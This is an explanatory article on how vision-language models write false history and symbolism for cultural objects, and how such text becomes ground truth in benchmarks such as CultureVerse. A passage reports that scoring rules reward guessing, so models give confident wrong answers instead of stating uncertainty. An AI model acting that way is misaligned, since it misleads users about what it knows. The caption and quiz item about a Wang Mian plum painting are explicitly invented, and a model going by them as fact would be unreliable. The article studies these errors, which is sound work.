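# Model-written background text as ground truth: how false cultural claims enter benchmarks and training data

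## What background text is and why datasets use models to write it

Background text describes what an image doesn't show, such as the history of the object pictured, its maker, its use or its symbolic meaning. Museum labels and catalogue entries are familiar examples. Researchers who build datasets of cultural images need large amounts of this text, and some now have a language model write it. They then use the model's text, some of which is plausible but false, as the correct answers in a test or as training data for other models.

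These datasets serve vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of images, questions or instructions about them, and an answer key, which is the full set of answers or reference texts that researchers use to score each model. They score a multiple-choice answer by matching a letter, and a description by comparing it with a reference text written beforehand. A training set often pairs images with texts in the same way, but developers use it to adjust the model, example by example, so that it becomes more likely to produce the paired text when it receives the image.

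Ground truth is the label or text in a dataset that researchers treat as correct when they score or train models. A hallucination is a fluent, model-written statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. The author model is the model that wrote a dataset's background text, questions or answers. It may or may not be one of the models that researchers later test on that dataset.

Art datasets included background text before language models could write it. *How to Read Paintings* presents SemArt, a collection that pairs paintings with comments like those in art catalogues. For *Artpedia*, Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2019) instead took the Wikipedia pages of 2,930 paintings, split the text into 28,212 sentences and labelled each one by hand as visual or contextual. Visual sentences describe how the painting looks, and contextual sentences cover anything else, such as the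 painter, the historical setting, artistic influences or the museum where the work hangs. For a painting of a man on a rocky precipice, the sentence about his dark green overcoat is visual, and the sentence that places the painting in the Kunsthalle Hamburg is contextual. Contextual sentences outnumber visual ones by 19,039 to 9,173, so about two thirds of what people wrote about these paintings on Wikipedia can't be checked by looking at the paintings.

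### Visible, record and interpretive claims

The Artpedia split is a good start, but its contextual category combines claims that need different kinds of checking. For the painting of the man on the precipice, one contextual sentence gives its location and another calls it one of the most representative works of Romanticism. A call to the museum can settle only the first. Dividing claims into three kinds works better. A person can check a visible claim by looking at the image. A record claim concerns maker, date, place or use, and checking it takes documents or catalogues. An interpretive claim concerns symbolic or cultural meaning, and it rests on scholarship or a community's own account.

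The division has an older basis in art history. In *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, Erwin Panofsky distinguished three levels of meaning, using the example of an acquaintance who lifts his hat in the street. At the first level, an observer needs only ordinary experience to see a man lifting his hat and perhaps sense his mood. At the second, the observer must know a custom to recognise the movement as a greeting. Panofsky traced this custom to medieval knights, who took off their helmets to show peaceful intentions. At the third, the gesture is a symptom of the man's whole outlook, as shaped by his period, class and education, although one gesture is not enough to reconstruct that outlook. In a painting, an observer first sees thirteen men around a table, then recognises the Last Supper, and finally interprets the work as an expression of the religious attitude of the Italian High Renaissance.

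Panofsky also asked how a reader interprets each level correctly, which is the question most relevant to datasets. Practical experience can mislead even at the first level. A child in mid-air in a painting by Rogier van der Weyden is an apparition, but a city in mid-air in a miniature from around the year 1000 is an ordinary city, because painters of that time used empty space as an abstract background. The viewer needs to know some history of style to tell the two apart.

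At the second level the reader needs to know texts, but texts can also mislead. A seventeenth-century picture by Francesco Maffei shows a young woman with a sword and a man's severed head on a dish. A modern scholar had published it as Salome with the head of John the Baptist. In the Bible, Salome receives the head on a dish but has no sword, while Judith beheads Holofernes with a sword but puts his head in a sack. Panofsky looked at earlier pictures, found several sixteenth-century Judiths with a dish but no Salome with a sword, and concluded that Maffei had painted Judith. Evidence can therefore show that an interpretive claim is wrong. For the third level Panofsky had only what he called "synthetic intuition", which the scholar checks against as many other documents of the period as they can master. He thought this level was the most exposed to the interpreter's own psychology.

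Visible claims correspond roughly to Panofsky's first level and interpretive claims to his second and third. Record claims have no level. Panofsky left dates, provenance and authorship mainly to the connoisseur, whose verdict, such as "Rembrandt around 1650", later research can confirm or overturn. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of art criticism built on Panofsky's method, fills this gap. One of its five layers is for historical context, which covers period, biography, schools and provenance.

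### A plum-blossom caption, claim by claim

The following caption is invented, and so is the painting:

> *A gnarled plum branch in ink rises from the lower left, its blossoms just opening. Wang Mian painted it in 1365 for a scholar's studio in Hangzhou. The plum stands for endurance, because it flowers in the cold. The broken bough mourns the fallen Song dynasty.*

It reads like a label, in one even tone. It contains six claims, which need quite different evidence.

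| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A plum branch in ink rises from the lower left, with blossoms just opening | Visible | The image, and a viewer who can tell plum from cherry |
| Wang Mian painted it | Record | Signature, seals, early catalogues, comparison with accepted works |
| He painted it in 1365 | Record | A dated inscription; the painter's life dates |
| He made it for a studio in Hangzhou | Record | A dedication or an ownership record, if one survives |
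| The plum stands for endurance | Interpretive | Poems and other writing of the period; scholarship on the motif |
| The broken bough mourns the Song | Interpretive | The painter's own inscription; failing that, an argument among historians |

The date is a deliberate error that no one could detect from the picture alone. Wang Mian was a real and famous painter of plum blossom, and the Cleveland Museum of Art's *Ink Plum* page gives his dates as 1287–1359.

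Attribution is often harder than that. Miami University's *Ink Plum Blossoms 墨梅圖* documents a scroll, now in the National Museum of Asian Art, that the painter signed with the two characters "Yansou" and no seal. A collector's 1569 record of buying it gives only "Yansou". A seventeenth-century owner labelled it as the work of Wang Yansou of the Northern Song. The imperial cataloguers of 1744 wrote "an artist of the Song dynasty" on the wrapper, but the jade pin that fastens it names Wang Yansou. Scholars were still publishing about the date and the painter's identity until at least the 1970s. A dataset with a single "artist" field could contain any of these answers.

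Even "Chinese" would be a record claim here, because the motif and manner alone do not show where a picture was made. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Plum Blossoms*, for example, is an ink painting by Matsumura Keibun, a Japanese artist of a Kyoto school who followed the conventions of Chinese painting manuals.

Museum curators broadly agree on the plum's meaning but stress different things. The Metropolitan Museum of Art, in its label for *Wintry plum*, a fourteenth-century scroll, describes the plum as a symbol of survival, rejuvenation and longevity. The Minneapolis Institute of Art, in its text for *Plum Blossom*, dated 1454, relates the toughness of the old tree to the moral toughness of the secluded scholar. The Cleveland curators mention winter and the approach of spring. "Endurance" fairly summarizes much of this, but a caption that gave it as the plum's only meaning would be too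 narrow.

The last claim in the caption is the riskiest, and it has a close parallel in real scholarship. *Poetic Approaches to Zhao Mengjian's Narcissus* (Cao, 2021) examines a long ink painting of narcissi that collectors and art historians have read as a symbol of loyalty to the Song. They had good reasons to read it this way. Chinese writers associated the flower with the loyal poet Qu Yuan, the painter belonged to the imperial family, and two poems mounted after the painting treat it as an image of a lost homeland. But Zhao Mengjian cannot have painted the scroll to mourn the dynasty, because he died before 1267 and the Song fell in 1279. Later loyalists did read the scroll as mourning for the Song, so a change of a few words can turn a true claim about its reception into a false one about the painter's intent.

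Claims about what a picture means depend on claims about what it shows. Panofsky pointed out that if the knife that identifies Saint Bartholomew turns out to be a corkscrew, the figure is not Saint Bartholomew. A mistake about what the picture shows therefore makes the interpretation wrong too, even if the symbolism would have been correct for the picture the writer had in mind.

Claims can be disputed or unrecorded as well as true or false. The attribution to Wang Yansou, for example, is disputed. If the invented scroll were real, there might well be no surviving record of whether it hung in the Hangzhou studio.

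### Why builders turn to models

Few people can write reliable background text. Yu and colleagues rely on critiques written by experts, and they had one to three annotators for each artistic tradition. For Korean painting, they could not find enough art historians who knew both languages the work required. One specialist wrote the critiques and a senior scholar reviewed all of them, so there was no second, independent annotator whose work could be compared with the first's. The Korean part of the benchmark has 151 images, compared with 4,041 for Western art.

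Existing text doesn't cover every artwork, either. Stefanini and colleagues could use only paintings with Wikipedia pages, and just 14 of their 2,930 date from before 1400. Museum catalogues go further back but also have gaps. In its record for *Wintry plum*, the Metropolitan Museum of Art describes the painter, Ni Jing, as otherwise unknown, puts a question mark after the dates of his activity, and gives the period as Yuan or Ming. One record cannot show how common such gaps are, but it does illustrate the problem for dataset builders. A builder whose template has a slot for "history" needs a sentence there even when a curator would leave a question mark, and a language model will write one for every image.

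Another reason to use models is the labour needed to cover many countries. Yun and Kim (2024) made this argument openly in *CIC*, an early attempt at captions that take account of culture. They considered having representatives of each cultural group collect images and write the annotations, but judged this unrealistic because recruiting would take a great deal of labour and representatives differ in how they understand their own culture. They did not estimate the labour involved, so the argument rests on their judgement, but it is persuasive for a dataset meant to cover a hundred countries.

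Yun and Kim instead used a chain of models. First, the captioning model BLIP2 wrote a plain description of the image. ChatGPT picked out the words in it that related to architecture, people, food and drink, dance and music, or religion. BLIP2 then answered prepared questions on those topics only, and ChatGPT rewrote the caption to include the answers. Yun and Kim limited the topics to keep ChatGPT from hallucinating cultural elements that the image did not contain.

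Forty-five participants from four broad regions each looked at ten images and chose which of four captions best described the cultural elements. They chose the new captions 62% of the time for the West, 55% for South Asia, 44% for Africa and 43% for East Asia, more often than those of any of three older captioning systems in every region. The new captions do cover culture better, but the vote is weak evidence that they are accurate, since a caption can win by mentioning more culture than its rivals even if some details are wrong. The captions also mostly described visible things such as clothing and building styles. Current models take the image directly, so they don't need the chain, but without the limits it imposed they can also write paragraphs of history about the image.

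### What makes a text ground truth

A text becomes ground truth when a dataset's builder puts it in the field for the correct answer, whether or not it is true. The scoring program cannot check the text against the scroll, the seals or the scholarship.

Human-written sources can also introduce false claims into a dataset. Panofsky noted that the Berlin Museum formerly listed a painting of Judith as "Salome", even though the painting includes Judith's maid, a sleeping soldier and the city of Jerusalem. A dataset built from that catalogue would have had "Salome" as the ground truth, and a model that correctly answered "Judith" would have been marked wrong.

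Even careful dataset builders have to make choices that the facts don't settle, such as how much detail to include. For *How Culturally Aware Are Vision-Language Models?*, Burda-Lassen, Chadha and colleagues (2024) built MOSAIC-1.5k, a dataset of 1,500 images of dances, mythical creatures, amulets and symbols. They researched each concept and wrote the ground truth by hand, keeping it to one sentence because captions are short. The sentence for Kathakali identifies it as one of the eight classical dance styles of India. Some of the models they tested added that it comes from Kerala, or described its costumes and stylised makeup, and the researchers acknowledged that these captions were more descriptive than their own ground truth.

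They also scored each caption 1 or 0 for cultural awareness. One picture showed a cornucopia, which is a sign of abundance, wealth and prosperity according to their key. Google's Gemini Pro Vision named the object without explaining it, and its caption received a 1. OpenAI's GPT-4V mentioned "abundance and fertility" but didn't use the word "cornucopia", and its caption received a 0. Another team might reasonably have reversed these scores.

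The most telling example is an omamori, a Japanese amulet. GPT-4V described it as a blank gift tag with a traditional Mizuhiki knot, "symbolizing affection, warmth, and well-wishes for the recipient". The caption sounds authoritative, but it gets both the object and its meaning wrong. The models in that study are long out of date, and the exact mistake matters less than the fact that GPT-4V was the model under test. The researchers could mark its description wrong because a person had written the answer key. If they had used GPT-4V as the author model, the same description would have become the ground truth.

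## How models come to write false history and symbolism

Many errors in background text resemble GPT-4V's mistake about the omamori. The model writes what is usually true of objects like the one pictured, so the sentence sounds right to anyone who doesn't know that particular object. These errors come partly from how language models produce text and partly from what dataset builders ask them to write.

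### From the prompt to a plausible sentence

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Developers set these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. No step in this process compares a finished sentence with the object it describes or with that object's records.

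Suppose a dataset builder shows a model the invented plum painting and asks for a label covering its history and symbolism. Museum labels usually plainly state a painter, a date and a purpose, so the model's most likely output includes all three. Once the model has written "Wang Mian painted it in", nearly every likely continuation is a year. If the training text included several pages about this painting, the correct year might be much more probable than the others. If it included none, the probabilities come from texts about Wang Mian, plum painting and the fourteenth century in general, so the model writes a year that would suit a typical work of that sort and bases later sentences on it.

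A builder's prompt can push in the same direction. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, gave fifteen vision-language models photographs of museum objects along with catalogue data, and asked for short museum-style descriptions. Their prompt told the models to invent nothing, to mark inferences with phrases such as "may suggest", and to include at least one detail specific to the object. But it also required them to go beyond what was visible. They were to "rely on common patterns in material culture, artistic traditions, and object types" where direct evidence was limited, and to attempt an interpretation even where the context was uncertain. These instructions made it hard for the models to leave out what they didn't know.

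False information in a prompt also influences the model's answer. In *WhiteTesseract*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a talking gallery guide on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and let visitors question it about reproductions of ten Claude Monet paintings. The system sent the model each painting's title and the visitor's words as text. The researchers had mistakenly entered *The Seine at Lavacourt* as *The Seine near Giverny*. All the answers about that painting were based on the wrong title, so they had to exclude the painting from their accuracy check.

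### Facts that training text states only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued mathematically that a model trained only on true text will still make false statements about rare facts. In one example, they asked an open model three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

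The argument starts from an easier task, in which the model sees a question with a proposed answer and only has to judge whether the answer is valid. A model that reliably wrote valid answers could also do this, because it would give valid answers a high probability and other answers a low one. A model that judges answers badly must therefore also write them badly. Its error rate in writing is provably at least twice its error rate in judging, apart from some correction terms.

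For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, this leads to a bound based on a simple count. With a probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − *ε* − *δ*

Here *s* is the number of questions that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. *ε* is a correction that shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. *δ* is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities it assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

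The number of facts that appear only once in a training set can be used to estimate how many never appear. A butterfly collector who has caught many species only once can expect to catch new species fairly often. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a training set, many others are probably missing, and the model can only guess those.

The result assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so nothing else the model has learned can help. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Finally, it assumes that the model is fairly well calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues expect of a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated and of little use.

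This argument fits cultural claims best when they are close to arbitrary facts, such as the exact year of a scroll or the name of a minor potter. These have hundreds of possible wrong answers, so the term 2/*m* is tiny. For a yes-or-no question, *m* is 1 and the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. Many facts about objects also follow partial patterns. For example, a vase in a Dutch style is usually Dutch. Such patterns help a model with typical objects but mislead it about exceptions, and the formula covers neither effect. It also doesn't apply to most interpretive claims, which can have several acceptable answers. The argument explains well why models get rare dates and names wrong, but it doesn't predict an error rate for background text.

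Kalai and colleagues also explained why guessing survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up favouring guessing, although test builders can reward "I don't know" instead.

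Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

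The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it isn't the share of all answers that are false. A model that got 70 of 100 questions right and guessed on half of the rest would give 15 false answers, while one that got 40 right and guessed on a tenth of the rest would give 6. The figures also don't come from tests on museum objects. Still, the range from 4% to 59% suggests that how often a model guesses depends a lot on how developers train it, so the choice of author model probably matters.

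### Attributing objects from a photograph

*Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can supply the catalogue details that background text needs. It used 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, including ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture from the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, East Asia and Europe. It gave nine vision-language models only the photographs and asked for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator. The prompt told them to mark any uncertain answer with a word such as "possibly" or to write "not sure".

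The researchers used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's text, to compare the answers with the curators' records. The judge accepted answers that were broadly consistent with the record, such as "Japan" for "Japanese". On average, the models matched between 36% and 50% of the fields. They matched all five fields for only 2% to 8% of the objects, partly because a sensible description of an object can differ from its catalogue title. Excluding the title raises the share of complete matches across all models from 6% to 13%.

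Some museum records had no entry for period, origin or creator, and for those fields the researchers used a different rule. An uncertain answer scored 1 and a definite one scored 0. Across all models, 65% of answers to empty fields were suitably uncertain, so the models gave a definite answer about 35% of the time. The results by field are more revealing than the total:

| Field | Answers that matched, where the museum had an entry | Uncertain answers, where it had none |
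|---|---|---|
| Title | 22–37% | No empty entries |
| Culture | 44–65% | No empty entries |
| Period | 38–60% | 39–61% |
| Origin | 40–55% | 42–56% |
| Creator | 16–32% | 78–94% |

*Ranges run from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring of the nine models.*

The models were usually cautious about naming makers. But when the museum gave no date or place, they supplied a definite one roughly half the time, despite the instruction to mark uncertainty. They may have learned this habit from museum labels, since "artist unknown" is a more familiar phrase than "place unknown", though the experiment didn't test this. A definite answer isn't necessarily false, since the museum's field may be empty only because nobody filled it in.

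The models did seem to have accurate information about a few objects. Every model matched all five fields more often than it would have if its successes in each field were independent, which would be at most about 3% of objects. For most objects, though, the models gave a mix of correct and incorrect answers. Of the answers that scored as correct for the creator, 84% came with an error in another field. Qwen3-VL-Flash's answers for one compote, a dish on a stem, would each be reasonable for some dish, but they don't describe the same one. It correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American factory, as the maker, but it placed the dish in Neoclassical European culture, dated it too early and gave its origin as France or Germany.

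One model identified a small American butter dish from 1885 as European, another as Japanese and a third as Chinese. Jiang and colleagues concluded from such cases that the models go by the style an object resembles rather than the history of how it was made. The regional results fit this explanation, since models matched the recorded culture for 55% to 84% of East Asian objects but only 23% to 51% of those from the Americas, where makers often worked in European styles. The explanation is convincing, though it is inferred from error patterns.

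A further experiment showed that models can decline to guess. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini only the museum's name and the object's title, without a photograph. The models gave no answer for 50% to 61% of the culture, period and origin fields and about 97% of the creator fields. Their scores for culture, period and origin were 13 to 32 points higher with photographs, so the images provided useful evidence. But the images also showed the object's style, which can lead a model to a confident wrong answer when the object is an exception to what its style suggests.

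The scores measure agreement with a catalogue, which may be wrong. About 88% of the model judge's decisions matched those of human annotators, but the annotators were among the paper's authors and had no specialist training in the traditions, and model judges can miss cultural errors that specialists would catch. The nine models are mostly small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Pixtral-12B. Today's strongest models may do considerably better, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact scores.

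### Turning descriptions back into pictures

Dataset builders usually want paragraphs rather than five short fields, and errors are harder to count in a paragraph. To address this, Jiang and colleagues turned descriptions back into pictures in *Polytropos*. They kept the five models whose texts most often passed an automatic check for grammar, coherence and completeness, and selected 374 of the Met and Getty objects. An image generator then drew each object from a model's unedited description, without the photograph. Another model, the recogniser, named a culture from the drawing alone, and a model judge compared that answer with the museum's record.

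The researchers also showed the recogniser the original photographs to see whether each description had "lost" or "gained" the recorded culture. A description lost the culture if the recogniser got it right from the photograph but not from the drawing, and gained it if the reverse happened. For 230 of the objects, they also had descriptions written by museum staff, which they put through the same steps.

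The recogniser named the recorded culture for 52% of the photographs and for 55% to 59% of the drawings based on model descriptions. Depending on the model, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right for 16% to 21% of objects. For the 230 objects with museum texts, drawings based on the curators' descriptions changed the answer from right to wrong in 11.7% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.9%. For drawings based on the models' descriptions, the ranges were 9.1% to 11.7% and 10.9% to 15.2%. The models' descriptions therefore led to new errors about as often as the curators' did, or slightly less often, and most models' descriptions led to more corrections.

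Jiang and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign of stereotyping. If a description leaves out what is unusual about a Chinese vase and includes what is common to Chinese vases, the drawing will look more Chinese than the vase does. Although the drawings often preserved an object's culture, the recogniser reported recognising the specific object in only 0.49% of them, compared with 2.67% of the photographs.

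These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Even with the original photographs, the recogniser got the culture wrong for nearly half and rarely identified the object. The 0.49% is nine drawings out of 1,821, and the researchers could verify only one of those nine identifications. For photographs, the recogniser claimed to identify ten objects out of 374, and the researchers verified three. They verified none of its identifications from drawings based on curators' texts, so this part of the test doesn't show that curators preserve an object's identity better than models do.

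A separate test of the texts gives some evidence that they do. A language model read each description and reported whether it recognised the specific object. It reported recognising the object in 33% of the museum texts and in 8% to 13% of the model texts about the same objects. The researchers could confirm correct identifications for only 9.6% of the museum texts, and for 5% to 8% of the model texts across all 374 objects. The gap between museum and model texts is much smaller when only confirmed identifications count.

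The image generator also introduces errors. One description called an object's culture American, but the recogniser classified the resulting drawing as European Rococo. The generator refused to produce 49 drawings on safety grounds, all from model descriptions, and the researchers counted those as failures. The overall rise in recognised cultures was clearly larger than chance variation for only two of the five models. The models had also seen catalogue data, so a description could increase recognition without any stereotyping by stating a culture that was not obvious from the photograph.

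The idea that models replace particular objects with typical ones therefore rests mainly on close reading of individual descriptions, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. *Pothen* independently supports the idea, because its models made a similar error without an image generator.

### Checking answers about heritage

Two other groups of researchers read the models' answers and labelled the errors. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the more alarming result in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*. They put 1,066 questions to five open language models and found that more than 65% of the answers were "misaligned". The text-only questions covered objects and traditions but also conservation, museum management, tourism and law. Heritage professionals chose keywords, GPT-4o drafted questions from them, and the professionals revised the drafts.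 GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and professionals reviewed the roughly 70% on which it was less confident.

The 65% covers eight kinds of problem, all labelled "misaligned", so it is not a rate of false statements. Some of these problems involve falsehood, such as wrong details and misunderstood symbols, while others involve omission or emphasis. For example, when explaining how the Benin Bronzes came to an American museum, a model stressed that the museum had bought them and played down the earlier British looting. Refusals to answer also counted as misaligned, under the heading "knowledge gap", even though declining is often better than inventing something. The most common problem was an answer that was too general or beside the point, followed by wrong details.

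The rate of wrong details is more relevant to background text, and it varied widely by topic. Depending on the model, 25% to 35% of answers about intangible heritage, such as folklore and customs, contained wrong details, compared with 3% to 8% of answers about qualities such as authenticity and rarity.

The models, which included LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were small and are now very old. Bu and colleagues link to the base versions, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such models often continue a question instead of answering it, which may explain many of the irrelevant answers. The researchers also limited answers to 70 words, which left little room for nuance. Their catalogue of errors is useful, but their headline figure is weak evidence about current models.

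Li and colleagues checked their Monet guide in more detail. Three researchers split its answers into single factual statements, compared each with art-historical sources, and marked it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. They settled disagreements by discussion. Across the nine paintings, 109 of 1,307 statements (about 8%) were incorrect. The rate ranged from 0.5% for a painting of water lilies and weeping willows to 27% for *Poppy Field*. Most of the errors concerned dates or the people and things depicted.

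Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and 8% would be too high for a current one on a painter this well known. But Monet is an easy subject, and the guide had the correct titles of these nine paintings. Accuracy also varied widely between paintings. Fame alone doesn't explain this, since *Poppy Field* is one of Monet's best-known works. Monet painted poppies several times, so the model may have mixed up facts about different pictures. A dataset builder who checked only the water lilies would have concluded that the guide was almost perfect.

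### Five kinds of error

The errors in these studies fall into five kinds, although one sentence can contain several. Separating them helps because a check that catches one kind can easily miss another.

An invented fact has no basis in the object or its records. *Polytropos* includes a set of Chinese stone panels. According to the account the researchers had, the patterns are natural, and someone chose the stones for their markings and mounted them. One model described the panels as "executed in ink on stone with subtle tonal gradations" and linked them to painting by Chinese scholars. The researchers had not confirmed how the panels were made, but if the account is right, no ink or painting was involved.

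In a wrong attribution, the model gives an object a maker, place or date that belongs to something else. *Pothen* includes an American celery vase that the United States Pottery Company made between 1849 and 1858. GPT-4.1-mini called it Dutch and assigned it to a Delftware workshop. This error is harder to detect than a made-up name would be, because Delftware workshops did make ceramics, and a checker who only looked up whether the maker was real would miss it. Dates can be wrong in the same way. For a Chinese basin dated 1825–1845, one model chose an emperor's reign that ended in 1722 and another chose one that began in 1875.

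Sometimes a model describes what is typical of a kind of object instead of the object itself. A Chinese wall painting in *Polytropos* shows a figure that human readers saw from behind, with a railing in front. A model wrote that the figure stood in a "frontal pose" and suggested that it was religious, ancestral or imperial. Figures of those kinds often face the viewer. Readers can catch this mistake by looking closely at the picture, but not from the text alone.

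A model can also give an object a symbolic meaning without evidence. Another object in *Polytropos* is a work of calligraphy titled *Poems on painting plum blossoms and bamboo*, which consists of writing and seals. A model described it as a celebration of the two plants and connected it with "moral character and philosophical virtue". Museum labels confirm that plum blossom carries such meanings in Chinese art, and the poems may well express them, but someone would have to read the poems to know. The title may have prompted the symbolism, but the researchers did not test this. Bu and colleagues give an example in which the meaning is wrong as well as unsupported. A model described the cross on old Kongo pottery as a symbol of heaven and earth, whereas scholars connect it with the cycle of life and reincarnation.

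The last kind of error is erasing a dispute. Bu and colleagues asked a model how Erlitou, a Bronze Age site in central China, relates to the Xia dynasty. Some archaeologists think the site may belong to the late Xia, while others connect it more closely with the early Shang culture. The model described Erlitou as a Xia site without qualification. "Some archaeologists identify Erlitou with the late Xia" would have been accurate. A fact-checker could mark the model's claim as true because respectable scholars support it, even though it leaves out the disagreement. Erasing disputes was the least common of the eight problems in the study, but it still affected 10% to 14% of answers about intangible heritage.

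## How generated text becomes an answer key

A benchmark builder can use a model's description directly as a reference text, but a multiple-choice benchmark needs questions with short answers. To make them, the builder usually chooses a concept, finds an image of it, has a model write a description, turns the description into a question with a correct answer and some wrong options, filters the results and releases what is left. An error can enter at any step, and it becomes harder to trace as the text around it gets shorter.

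### From a concept to a scored question

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) described in *CultureVLM* how they built CultureVerse, a set of questions about foods, festivals, landmarks and other cultural subjects from 188 countries and regions. They published their prompts, which makes the steps unusually easy to follow.

To choose concepts, they gave Wikipedia articles to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and asked it to list up to ten famous cultural elements from each. They merged duplicates and kept only names that came up at least twice in a country's articles. GPT-4o then removed entries that were too broad, such as "Imperial Cuisine", or too widespread, such as steak. This step might still assign a concept to the wrong country or include one with no single appearance. "Chinese plum-blossom painting" would be a poor choice because Matsumura Keibun's Japanese picture could easily pass for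 one. Requiring repeated mentions removes one-off slips but not common misconceptions. Someone who knows the country can still catch those at this stage, with the Wikipedia article available to check.

The researchers then searched Google Images for each concept and saved five pictures, one for testing and four for training. The typical error at this step is a picture of something similar. A search for a plum painting by Wang Mian might return a later copy or a follower's work, which would pair a true description with the wrong object. A person could catch this by comparing the picture with the museum's own photograph, but a model that checks whether the picture shows plum blossom would miss it.

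The description, which Liu and colleagues call an "introduction", comes next. It can include an invented date or a borrowed attribution, or present a disputed claim as settled. But this is also the best stage to catch such errors, because each claim is still in a full sentence that a checker can compare with a catalogue or an article.

For the question, the researchers gave GPT-4o the image, the concept's name and the introduction, and asked for four "somewhat confusing" options, only one of them correct. In one example from their prompt, the introduction states that Peking duck dates back to the Yuan dynasty and became a staple under the Ming. The question asks in which dynasty it became a staple, and the options are Tang, Song, Ming and Qing. The correct answer, Ming, comes from the introduction, and nothing else in the introduction affects the score.

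Writing wrong options creates a new kind of error, because each one is a claim that an answer is false. Suppose a question asked what the plum blossom symbolises and offered endurance, rejuvenation, longevity and wealth. If the key were "endurance", a model that chose "longevity" would be marked wrong, although the Metropolitan Museum of Art's label for *Wintry plum* supports that answer too. A reader who knows the subject can spot the error from the question alone.

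A question can also contain claims that nobody scores. One CultureVerse sample concerns Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos. It describes the structure as originally a Hindu temple and asks which king reigned during its major reconstruction. Only the king's name affects the score. If the statement about the temple were wrong, every model could still answer correctly, so the results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

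Filtering removes questions that are unclear, too easy or open to two answers, but it can miss false ones. A model judge given only the question and the introduction will pass any false claim that appears in both. A check against an outside source can catch such claims, and Liu and colleagues had people check the test questions, partly through web searches.

After release, users may have only the image, the question, the options and the letter of the answer marked correct. Unless the builder also published the introduction and its sources, someone who doubts the answer can't see where the claim came from and has to research the question from scratch.

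### How a hedge disappears

The plum-blossom caption shows how a careful statement can become an unqualified answer. Suppose a curator had written this about the invented painting:

> *Some historians read the broken bough as mourning for the Song dynasty, though the painter's inscription does not mention it.*

A model that condenses this for a label might write "The broken bough mourns the fallen Song dynasty", as in the original caption. A second prompt then turns the label into a question:

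> *What does the broken bough in this painting mourn?*
> *(A) The death of the painter's teacher*
> *(B) The fall of the Song dynasty*
> *(C) The loss of a family home*
> *(D) The end of the Tang dynasty*
> *Correct answer: B*

The label already omits "some historians" and the evidence against their reading. The question also assumes that the bough mourns something. No answer option lets a tested model say that the evidence is thin. If a model that would have said so picks B as the expected answer, it gets the same point as a model that has never encountered the dispute.

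A multiple-choice question can avoid this. The builder could ask which event some historians have connected with the bough, and B would then be true. This changes an interpretive claim about the painting into a record claim about what historians have written, which is much easier to check. A CultureVerse sample about Florence Cathedral does the same with a legend. The question is what purpose a stone head served "according to the legend", and the answer is that it commemorated the donor of a bell. The key is right if that is the legend, whatever the real reason for the carving.

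A question can also keep a hedge that has no effect on scoring. Another CultureVerse sample, about Peking Opera, asks what a character's face paint and costume "might" symbolise. "Might" suggests that other readings are possible, but only the option naming the character's social status and role earns credit, and the other three score nothing.

### What the author model had to work with

How much a builder needs to check depends partly on what the author model received. Three other datasets started from different material. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) introduces I-HallA, which tests whether image generators draw real things correctly. *Time Travel* (Ghaboura, More and colleagues, 2025) presents TimeTravel, a benchmark of museum objects with written descriptions. *VQArt-Bench* (Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela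 del Castillo, 2025) uses models to turn Wikipedia articles about artworks into questions.

| Dataset | What the author model received | What it had to supply | Form of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureVerse (knowledge questions) | A name and a country | The history, significance and legends | One of four options |
| I-HallA | A textbook caption and a picture | The facts that make the picture right or wrong | One of five options |
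| TimeTravel | A museum record, often incomplete | A full description, including context | A paragraph |
| VQArt-Bench | A Wikipedia article of at least 400 words | The questions and wrong options | One of four options |

### A name and a country

The CultureVerse prompt for introductions gives only the name and country of each concept. It includes neither the image nor the Wikipedia article where GPT-4o had found the name, so the model had to write the history and significance from what it had learned in training.

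Liu and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendix which model wrote the introductions. It was probably GPT-4o, since they used it to extract the concepts, write the questions and do the first screening.

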